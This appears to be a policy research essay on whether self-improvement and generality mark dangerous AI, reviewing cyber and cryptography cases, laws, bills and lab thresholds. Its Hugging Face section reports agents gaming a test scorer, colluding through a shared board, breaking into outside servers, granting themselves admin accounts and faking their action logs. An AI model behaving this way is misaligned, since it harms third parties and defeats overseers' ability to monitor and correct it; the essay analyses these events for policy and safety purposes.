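Generality adds less to this danger than it might seem. If a program could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos Preview but do nothing else, it would be about as useful as Mythos Preview to a criminal who already knew which hospital to attack.

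### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it, is harder to repair than ordinary software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a deliberately reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

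On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and say there is no immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

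The two companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The precautions are better evidence of that than the reassurance, since companies don't normally cut years from the schedule for a difficult technical change without a strong reason. Neither company has suggested that its models rewrote themselves to make the discovery. The weaknesses had always been there, and two laboratories found some independently, so a third could too.

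Fixing a weak algorithm means replacing it everywhere, and even that may not undo the damage. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect encryption. If they do, new algorithms will protect future messages but not old ones already intercepted and stored.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People directed the search in both of those cases, but in July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very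 persistent, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a software service they all used. About 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages were among the 198.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of 533 agents already using the message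 board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had found a way to produce the right answer to any of the tasks within four hours. But they thought that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get round.

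OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

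The agents changed a lot of software. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, altered one of its private code repositories and copied others. They created administrator accounts for themselves inside OpenAI. They also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

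Agents faked these entries by replacing part of the software that carried out their commands. That software is part of the scaffold, so under a broad definition some of the agents modified themselves. But they did it to disguise cheating, and it didn't make them better at breaking into computers. OpenAI attributes the incident to the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages from other agents. Its explanation doesn't involve agents changing their own weights.

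However, OpenAI's training had changed the weights in a way that made the attack more likely. During training, models had sometimes got round obstacles by improper means and been rewarded for succeeding, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. It is a real but partial example of the inherited flaws described in Gong and colleagues' survey, and it came from a training process that people had designed and started.

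Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, although it had noticed related activity on 27 June and decided not to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. In early follow-up experiments, models were up to 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when given the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. The danger therefore depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the agents, as well as on what they could do.

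### What produced the danger?

| Case | Main sources of the danger | What has limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules | Skill at one task; a person's choice of goal | Nobody made the molecules |
| Biological design tools | Skill at one task; open access; possible human intent | Need for expertise, materials and a laboratory |
| Knight Capital | Permission to trade without approval; speed | The firm could stop the software |
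| Software flaws | Ability; speed; possible human intent | Restricted access; repairs |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Ability; possible human intent | Secrecy; replacement algorithms |
| Hugging Face | Autonomy; number of copies; ability; access to shared software | Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI shut the models down |

Self-modification isn't a main source of danger in any of these cases. Generality matters most in the last one, where agents had to plan, persuade each other and divide up work that nobody had designed for them. A narrow system such as a chess engine would not have done this. In the other cases, a narrow system was enough or probably would have been.

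Tests of a single model can miss what many copies can do together. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it worked. One reason is that when an agent learns something by wrecking its own run, only other agents can use the information.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the common claim can accept all this but reply that these dangers are of an ordinary kind. Knight's losses stopped when the software stopped. Programmers can repair flaws and replace algorithms, and Hugging Face shut out its attackers within days. The worst outcomes from toxic molecules or engineered viruses would need people who wanted to cause them, and governments have long experience of watching, deterring and arresting such people. The survivors of each accident or attack can also improve the rules.

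A general AI that kept improving itself might become impossible for its supervisors to correct or switch off. If it also had goals that conflicted with human survival, people might not survive its first serious failure. This is close to Musk's reason for calling only superintelligence a species-level risk.

On this view, even a small probability justifies a separate category. A 1% chance of killing all roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any accident or war has caused. That figure leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Knight's $460 million loss and the damage at Hugging Face are trivial by comparison.

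The argument about stakes is sound, because a harm that prevents any later correction deserves more caution than one people can learn from, even if it is much less likely. But the reply also rests on three doubtful assumptions: that harm from the other systems is bounded, that it requires human misuse, and that permanent loss of control requires self-improvement.

The Knight Capital accident did not involve human misuse, and nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. In both cases people made mistakes, which deterrence and policing do little to prevent.

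"Bounded" can mean that a harm is limited in size or that people can reverse it, and a harm can be one without the other. Exposing a stored archive of private messages would be limited in size, but nobody could make the messages secret again. Nobody can withdraw an open-source biological tool either. An engineered pandemic might be neither limited nor reversible, because a virus copies itself. The AI tool that helped design the virus could be narrow and unchanging, and could have been switched off long before the virus spread. Killing every human would still be far harder than causing a terrible pandemic, and RAND's ratings are not evidence that any present tool could help someone do it.

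Permanent loss of control might not require self-improvement, although the evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for several days, even though none of them became a better model. It recovered because it still controlled the computers they ran on. A large group of equally capable agents that had copied themselves to computers around the world would be much harder to stop, even if their weights never changed. The July attack is some evidence that agents will cooperate against their developer's wishes. But the agents in that attack were trying to pass a test, not to escape or take power, and the attack doesn't show that agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

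Self-improvement would still make the problem worse. Defenders can study the limits of a fixed model and prepare for them, however many copies there are, but a model that keeps improving may get past defences that worked the week before. This is a good theoretical reason to expect self-improvement to raise the chance of a permanent loss of control, though nobody has measured by how much.

### A line for serious harm and a line for extinction

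How well the claim holds up depends on what the line is for. If the line is meant to separate systems that could do serious harm from those that could not, it fails the first of the four tests of a useful line, because too much of the danger is on the side it treats as safe. A regulator who relaxed about narrow systems and general systems with fixed weights would be ignoring tools that could help start a pandemic, models that can find thousands of ways into important software, and agents that have already broken into a company.

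The claim is stronger when applied to extinction-level harm. None of the six cases came close to threatening human survival, and the most developed arguments for such a threat concern AI that can act in many domains and become too capable to control. The claim is better supported on generality than on self-rewriting, because taking control from all of humanity would require planning, persuasion, technical skill and much else. Self-rewriting is one way for a system to reach that level of ability, but developers could also get it there by training successive models in the ordinary way.

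The evidence for this second line is also weaker. People have observed the smaller harms, or at least the abilities behind them, while the case for extinction rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. The lack of direct evidence is not a reason to dismiss that case, since such evidence would come too late. But a government that adopted the line to prevent extinction would still need separate rules for biological tools, cyberattacks and large groups of agents.

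## How laws and company rules define the threshold

The main laws on powerful AI define it by its generality and the computing power used to train it, and hardly mention self-improvement. Several American bills from late 2026 single out AI that improves itself, while the largest AI companies' safety policies depend on how much AI has sped up AI research. A system can easily fall under one of these rules but not the others.

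### Generality and computing power

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the most direct legal definition of generality, describing a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't give a number of tasks, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rougher test. A model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations normally qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to play chess doesn't qualify, even above that figure.

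Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet basic duties, such as documenting how they trained the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, which 10,000 chips could complete in about 12 days if each performed 10^15 operations a second. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission decides. The Commission can also add models below this threshold.

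Self-improvement appears only in text that supports the EU AI Act's rules. The Act's preamble mentions models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers can also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code's long list of abilities to consider includes self-improvement and the automation of AI research, but neither triggers a duty by itself.

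California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also combines generality with computing power. It defines a "frontier model" as one designed for "generality of output" and trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

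SB 53 requires each large developer to choose its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities become too dangerous, rather than setting one in law. Developers must also explain how they test for these thresholds. The law covers catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, which matters for self-improvement because a model that helps build its successor may never be sold.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. New York requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

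Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can measure it and roughly estimate it before a training run starts, but it is a less reliable guide to danger. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as one of the estimates above suggests, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only about 10^25 in two years (10^26 ÷ 9). A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying far below California's threshold.

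Counting training operations also leaves out changes to the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine got much better at programming without further training of its underlying model. A law based on training operations would apply to a self-improving system that trained a large successor, but an agent could rewrite its own tools indefinitely without getting closer to the threshold.

### Bills about AI that improves itself

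A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would write something close to the common claim into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all three features.

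That last provision addresses a real problem, since a developer can turn a chatbot into a self-modifying agent by changing its permissions. But because the definition requires all three features, it would apply only at a late stage. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at most other work would not meet it, even though it could drive a self-sustaining acceleration. Senator Bernie Sanders also drew the line at superintelligence in a September 2026 bill that would ban it permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

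Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a ban on self-improvement itself. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes a summary of the planned bill. It would ban models that do either of two things:

- improve themselves recursively;
- alter, without human involvement, their main goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down.

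The ban would end only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license model training and deployment, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

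What the first part would ban depends on how the final text defines recursive self-improvement. The strictest definition, a system that develops its own successor alone, would cover nothing that exists, while a definition that included any compounding gain from using AI in AI development would ban ordinary work at all four companies. The second part is clearer and fits the evidence on safety testing better, because tests lose most of their value when a system can alter the controls around it. The second part also comes closest to describing the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped their sandboxes and gave themselves administrator accounts at OpenAI.

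On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the act would limit the computing resources companies can use to develop recursive self-improvement. Frontier developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, which independent evaluators would check.

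Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the limit would be a share of each laboratory's computing power and would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would adjust it every quarter.

A limit on the share wouldn't necessarily limit the amount. If the cap were 20%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for self-improvement, and 60,000 if it expanded to 300,000. The office would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount steady.

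Deciding which computing power counts would be harder still. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the monthly reports would separate risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. These categories don't distinguish self-improvement from other research and development. An agent at OpenAI or Anthropic might use the same chips to fix a customer-billing program and then to speed up a training run. The same article describes the cap as applying to computing power used to build more capable systems, which would be much broader than self-improvement and could include training any new model.

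The bill is part of a larger package. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers intend the package to establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems. Becker's cap, by contrast, would allow some self-improvement to continue. Other bills would place state evaluators inside large laboratories and make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Lawmakers begin work on the bills in earnest on 4 January 2027.

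Three broader proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so officials wouldn't have to prove that a system was improving itself. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Act's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in November, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

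| Proposal | What the rule applies to | Who would decide | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Superintelligence that might modify itself beyond human control | Department of Energy | Introduced September 2025; not law |
| Khanna | Recursive self-improvement; a model changing its own goals or controls | A new federal agency | Planned, September 2026 |
| Becker | Computing power spent on recursive self-improvement | California's Office of Emergency Services | Introduced December 2026 |
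| SAFE AI | Frontier models, including how fast they improve | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Outline, November 2026 |
| MONITOR | The release of advanced models | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposed; not law |
| FRONTIER | Frontier models, without binding federal standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposed; not law |

Britain has called for an international agreement but has not yet defined the threshold. On 30 November 2026, in a speech titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. "Without human direction" is a demanding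 condition, because even a laboratory where AI systems did the work of thousands of researchers would not meet it if a handful of human managers directed them.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research, based on what research work AI could replace or how much it speeds that work up. None of these thresholds depends on a system rewriting its own code.

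OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, improvements the size of a model generation take a fifth as long as they did in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example).

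These descriptions are hard to test, even though they are easy to picture. OpenAI's automated "research intern" sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but we can't tell from the job titles whether thousands of such interns working day and night would help a researcher as much as one good engineer.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also has two levels. One applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The other applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

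Anthropic's rule is the most detailed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that one of two things is true:

- its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost;
- AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration", which means at least a doubling of its pace, probably because of automated AI research.

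Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as achieving two normal years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the pace would then mean an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one. This is not the same as each researcher getting twice as much done.

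This threshold has changed repeatedly. The original version, from October 2024, applied if AI could do all the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or could dramatically accelerate progress. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into two thresholds. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The present version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic suggests in it that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

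### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic soon faced a close case under the doubling rule. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

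METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, as Anthropic had said, but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

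The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the estimates cannot establish which side of 2 the company is on. In the policy's own example, a pace of 1.97 gives a 76-fold scaleup in a year (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at the threshold. METR's later estimate for October was also about 2, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, which correspond to scaleups of 17-fold and 729-fold.

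More precise data wouldn't settle the matter, because the rule combines several judgements:

- **The pace.** The doubling is in "AI aggregate capabilities", so someone has to choose a scale that combines very different skills.
- **The comparison.** The pace has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also has to be double the fastest rate Anthropic observed before that help, over at least three generations of models.
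- **The cause.** It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- **The future.** If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The rule also applies if Anthropic "expects" a doubling, and sets no time limit. A company that estimates it is just short of a doubling and speeding up could reasonably expect to pass that mark within months.

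Anthropic revised the comparison with past progress in July because it had caused problems. Suppose AI research has become harder, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI tools restore the old pace. AI would then be doubling the pace of progress, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might keep offsetting the help from AI. It described the threshold as an attempt to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and said that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

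The revision is reasonable because a company making steady progress isn't showing the runaway pattern that the threshold is meant to detect. But the revised rule can miss a large increase in AI's share of the work. In this example, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, and the company could come to depend on it completely without a noticeable change in the overall pace.

The new wording took effect a week before the date that the August report covers. Nothing published shows that Anthropic changed it to avoid crossing the threshold, and the company had already clarified a related point in April. Even so, Anthropic can rewrite the rule that binds it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects any leading laboratory to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects laboratories to act on a model that seems dangerous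 even if it technically stays below the threshold. On that view, the thresholds indicate how a company thinks but don't reliably bind it.

Anthropic's policy has also changed how it treats uncertainty about whether a model has reached a threshold. The October 2024 version required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. A model with an estimated factor of 1.97 could hardly have passed that test. The current threshold applies when Anthropic determines that a model has met it, so if the company is unsure, it can continue to treat the model as below the threshold.

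Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The trust can request an external review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August report. METR still reviewed the section on automated research as part of its wider assessment.

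Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop anything. It would make a full external review compulsory if the public version of a risk report left out important information. It could also commit Anthropic to delaying development, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. At this level, the policy recommends much stronger safeguards for the whole industry, including security against well-resourced attackers trying to steal models, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

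Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It is most concerned about a scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In the policy's example, the normal pace is ninefold a year, so doubling it gives an 81-fold scaleup. A thousandfold scaleup takes only about 3.1 times the normal pace, since 9^3.14 is about 1,000. The warning could therefore come fairly soon before the lower end of the dangerous range, particularly if progress is speeding up.

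Anthropic has a separate test for whether AI could replace its research staff. Models have to find the underlying cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its researchers.

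This gives the company a number to track, but diagnosing a known problem is only part of research. The test is also of little use for detecting acceleration before full replacement, which METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. Many older tests no longer help. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best task-based ones have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum to show further gains.

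### The rules applied to four systems

The table shows which of the four example systems from the opening section each rule covers. It assumes that the protein-design model took little computing power to train, and that a large company trained the chatbot and the agent's model with more than 10^26 operations. The program-search system uses a smaller language model. The entries for Khanna's and Becker's bills are based on news reports.

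| Rule | Protein-design model | Chatbot with fixed weights | Program-search system that improves its own search code | Agent that edits its scaffold or trains a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Missed | Caught, with the stricter duties | Only the language model inside it | The model is caught, whatever the agent edits |
| California's SB 53 | Missed | Caught | Missed | The model is caught, whatever the agent edits |
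| Hawley and Blumenthal | Missed | Missed, unless easily modified to meet all three conditions | Missed | Caught only if it meets all three conditions |
| Khanna | Not banned | Not banned, but may need a licence | Banned on a literal reading | Probably banned |
| Becker | Missed | No cap on serving customers; training the next model might count | Capped only if a covered laboratory runs it | Capped if a covered laboratory runs it |
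| Anthropic's threshold | Missed | Caught if it doubles the pace of AI progress | Caught only if it does the same | Caught if it does the same or can replace the research staff |

None of these rules restricts the protein-design model. SB 53 counts help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk only when it comes from a frontier model. Someone could use a narrow open-source tool to design a more dangerous virus without any of these rules applying to the tool's developer. A threshold based on recursive self-improvement would not cover the tool either, because it never changes itself.

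The laws in force cover the chatbot and would also cover a model like Mythos Preview, which can find thousands of software flaws without changing its weights. This is an advantage over a rule based only on self-improvement. The drawback is that the European definition of a general-purpose model also includes many modest chatbots that pose no unusual danger, although their developers have much lighter duties.

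A definition can also make the opposite mistake and cover harmless systems. Khanna's ban, read literally, would cover the Self-Taught Optimizer, a harmless program-search system. It might also cover a university experiment that let a small agent rewrite its tools on a sealed-off computer. A regulator focused on four large companies would probably leave such work alone, but the definition would not require it to. The Hawley and Blumenthal definition avoids this problem by also requiring broad ability.

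A cap on self-improvement could also restrict safety research. When Anthropic's agents studied how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, AI was doing AI research, and the results could have gone into training a better model. If a cap counted all such work as self-improvement, it would restrict research that the bill's supporters want more of. Becker's bill would at least require companies to report spending on risk mitigation separately, but this would give them a reason to label as much work as possible as risk mitigation.

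A company that automates nearly everything but has a person approve each new model is harder to classify. A ban on AI that improves itself without human direction would not cover it, even if the approval had become a formality. Anthropic's threshold would cover it if the pace of progress doubled, because the threshold depends on that pace regardless of who approves the models. But the company would have to measure the pace over several generations of models, and by the time it was sure the pace had doubled, the models that caused the doubling might already have built their successors.

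## Other ways to draw the line

Several people have proposed drawing the line somewhere other than at generality or self-improvement alone. The same four tests apply to their proposals. A useful line tracks danger, is observable, excludes ordinary software and leaves time to respond.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, takes the letters AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he places the main danger where three properties overlap:

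- **Autonomy:** the system carries out long series of actions with little supervision.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A self-driving car has the first property, GPT-4 had the second, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has the third. Aguirre's rules get stricter with each added property. Developers of a system with all three would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had taken reasonable care. He would also limit training to 10^27 operations in total and running a system to 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 chips would reach the second limit if each performed 10^15 operations a second.

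This fits the break-in at Hugging Face well, since the agents behind it had all three properties and didn't need to become better models. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) similarly treats self-improvement as frightening when combined with rogue agents and a loss of human control, but not dangerous by itself.

Aguirre's scheme works less well for biological design tools. A program that helps design a deadlier virus may have only one of the three properties, which puts it in a low tier. He does leave room for extra rules for particular risky uses. Autonomy is also hard to assess, because a developer can add it to a chatbot by writing a new scaffold. Only the computing caps are easy to measure, and more efficient algorithms steadily weaken them.

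### How much of the loop runs without people?

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wants a line based on self-improvement, which it doesn't expect to arrive at a single moment. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This definition excludes one-off or trivial edits. It doesn't specify how large an improvement has to be, and the institute acknowledges that nobody agrees on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

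The Chinese article *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), published by 虎嗅网 in July 2026, breaks full recursive self-improvement into five steps. The system finds its own weaknesses, proposes a remedy, carries it out, judges the result independently, and repeats the process with less and less human help. The article then sorts AI development into five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the rules require |
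|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources; compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

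(35 other Chinese researchers published a different five-level map of self-improving AI in September, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).)

The levels come with four "gates". One restricts the system's permission to modify itself and do original research, and another controls its access to important resources such as chips. A third divides the work so that no single system can propose, make and judge the same change. The last requires a person to approve every major change before deployment. Developers would also have to keep logs that nobody can alter, give outside bodies real access to their models, and carry liability insurance that matches the system's level.

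The third gate has the best evidence behind it, since safety tests lose most of their value once a system can alter them. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, told 张 (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, that in his own work on self-improving AI, systems sometimes report a task as finished when they have instead changed the measure of success. The gate would still need an independent judge, and a second copy of the same model would not be enough.

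The levels are harder to apply than the gates. AlphaEvolve fits level 2 fairly well when a user gives it a fixed scoring function, but a whole company is harder to place. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that by September, AI was mainly responsible for 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, which suggests level 4. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, which suggests a lower level. A regulator could at least ask for the second kind of figure, which comes much closer to measuring how much of the loop runs without human instruction.

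### A limit on capability

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, however a developer achieves that capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They don't think giving AI good goals would be enough, and warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

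A limit of this kind needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should compare how well their models predict. The measure works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then over n tokens:

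log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/2, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. Its average uncertainty is therefore equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

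OpenAI measures log-perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay, in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

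That uncertainty is the best argument for Pachocki's proposal to limit models by their perplexity. Most capability thresholds cover only dangers that someone has thought of, whereas a perplexity limit would stop a model even if nobody had identified the danger. It would also apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

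There may not be much time to agree on where to draw the line. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

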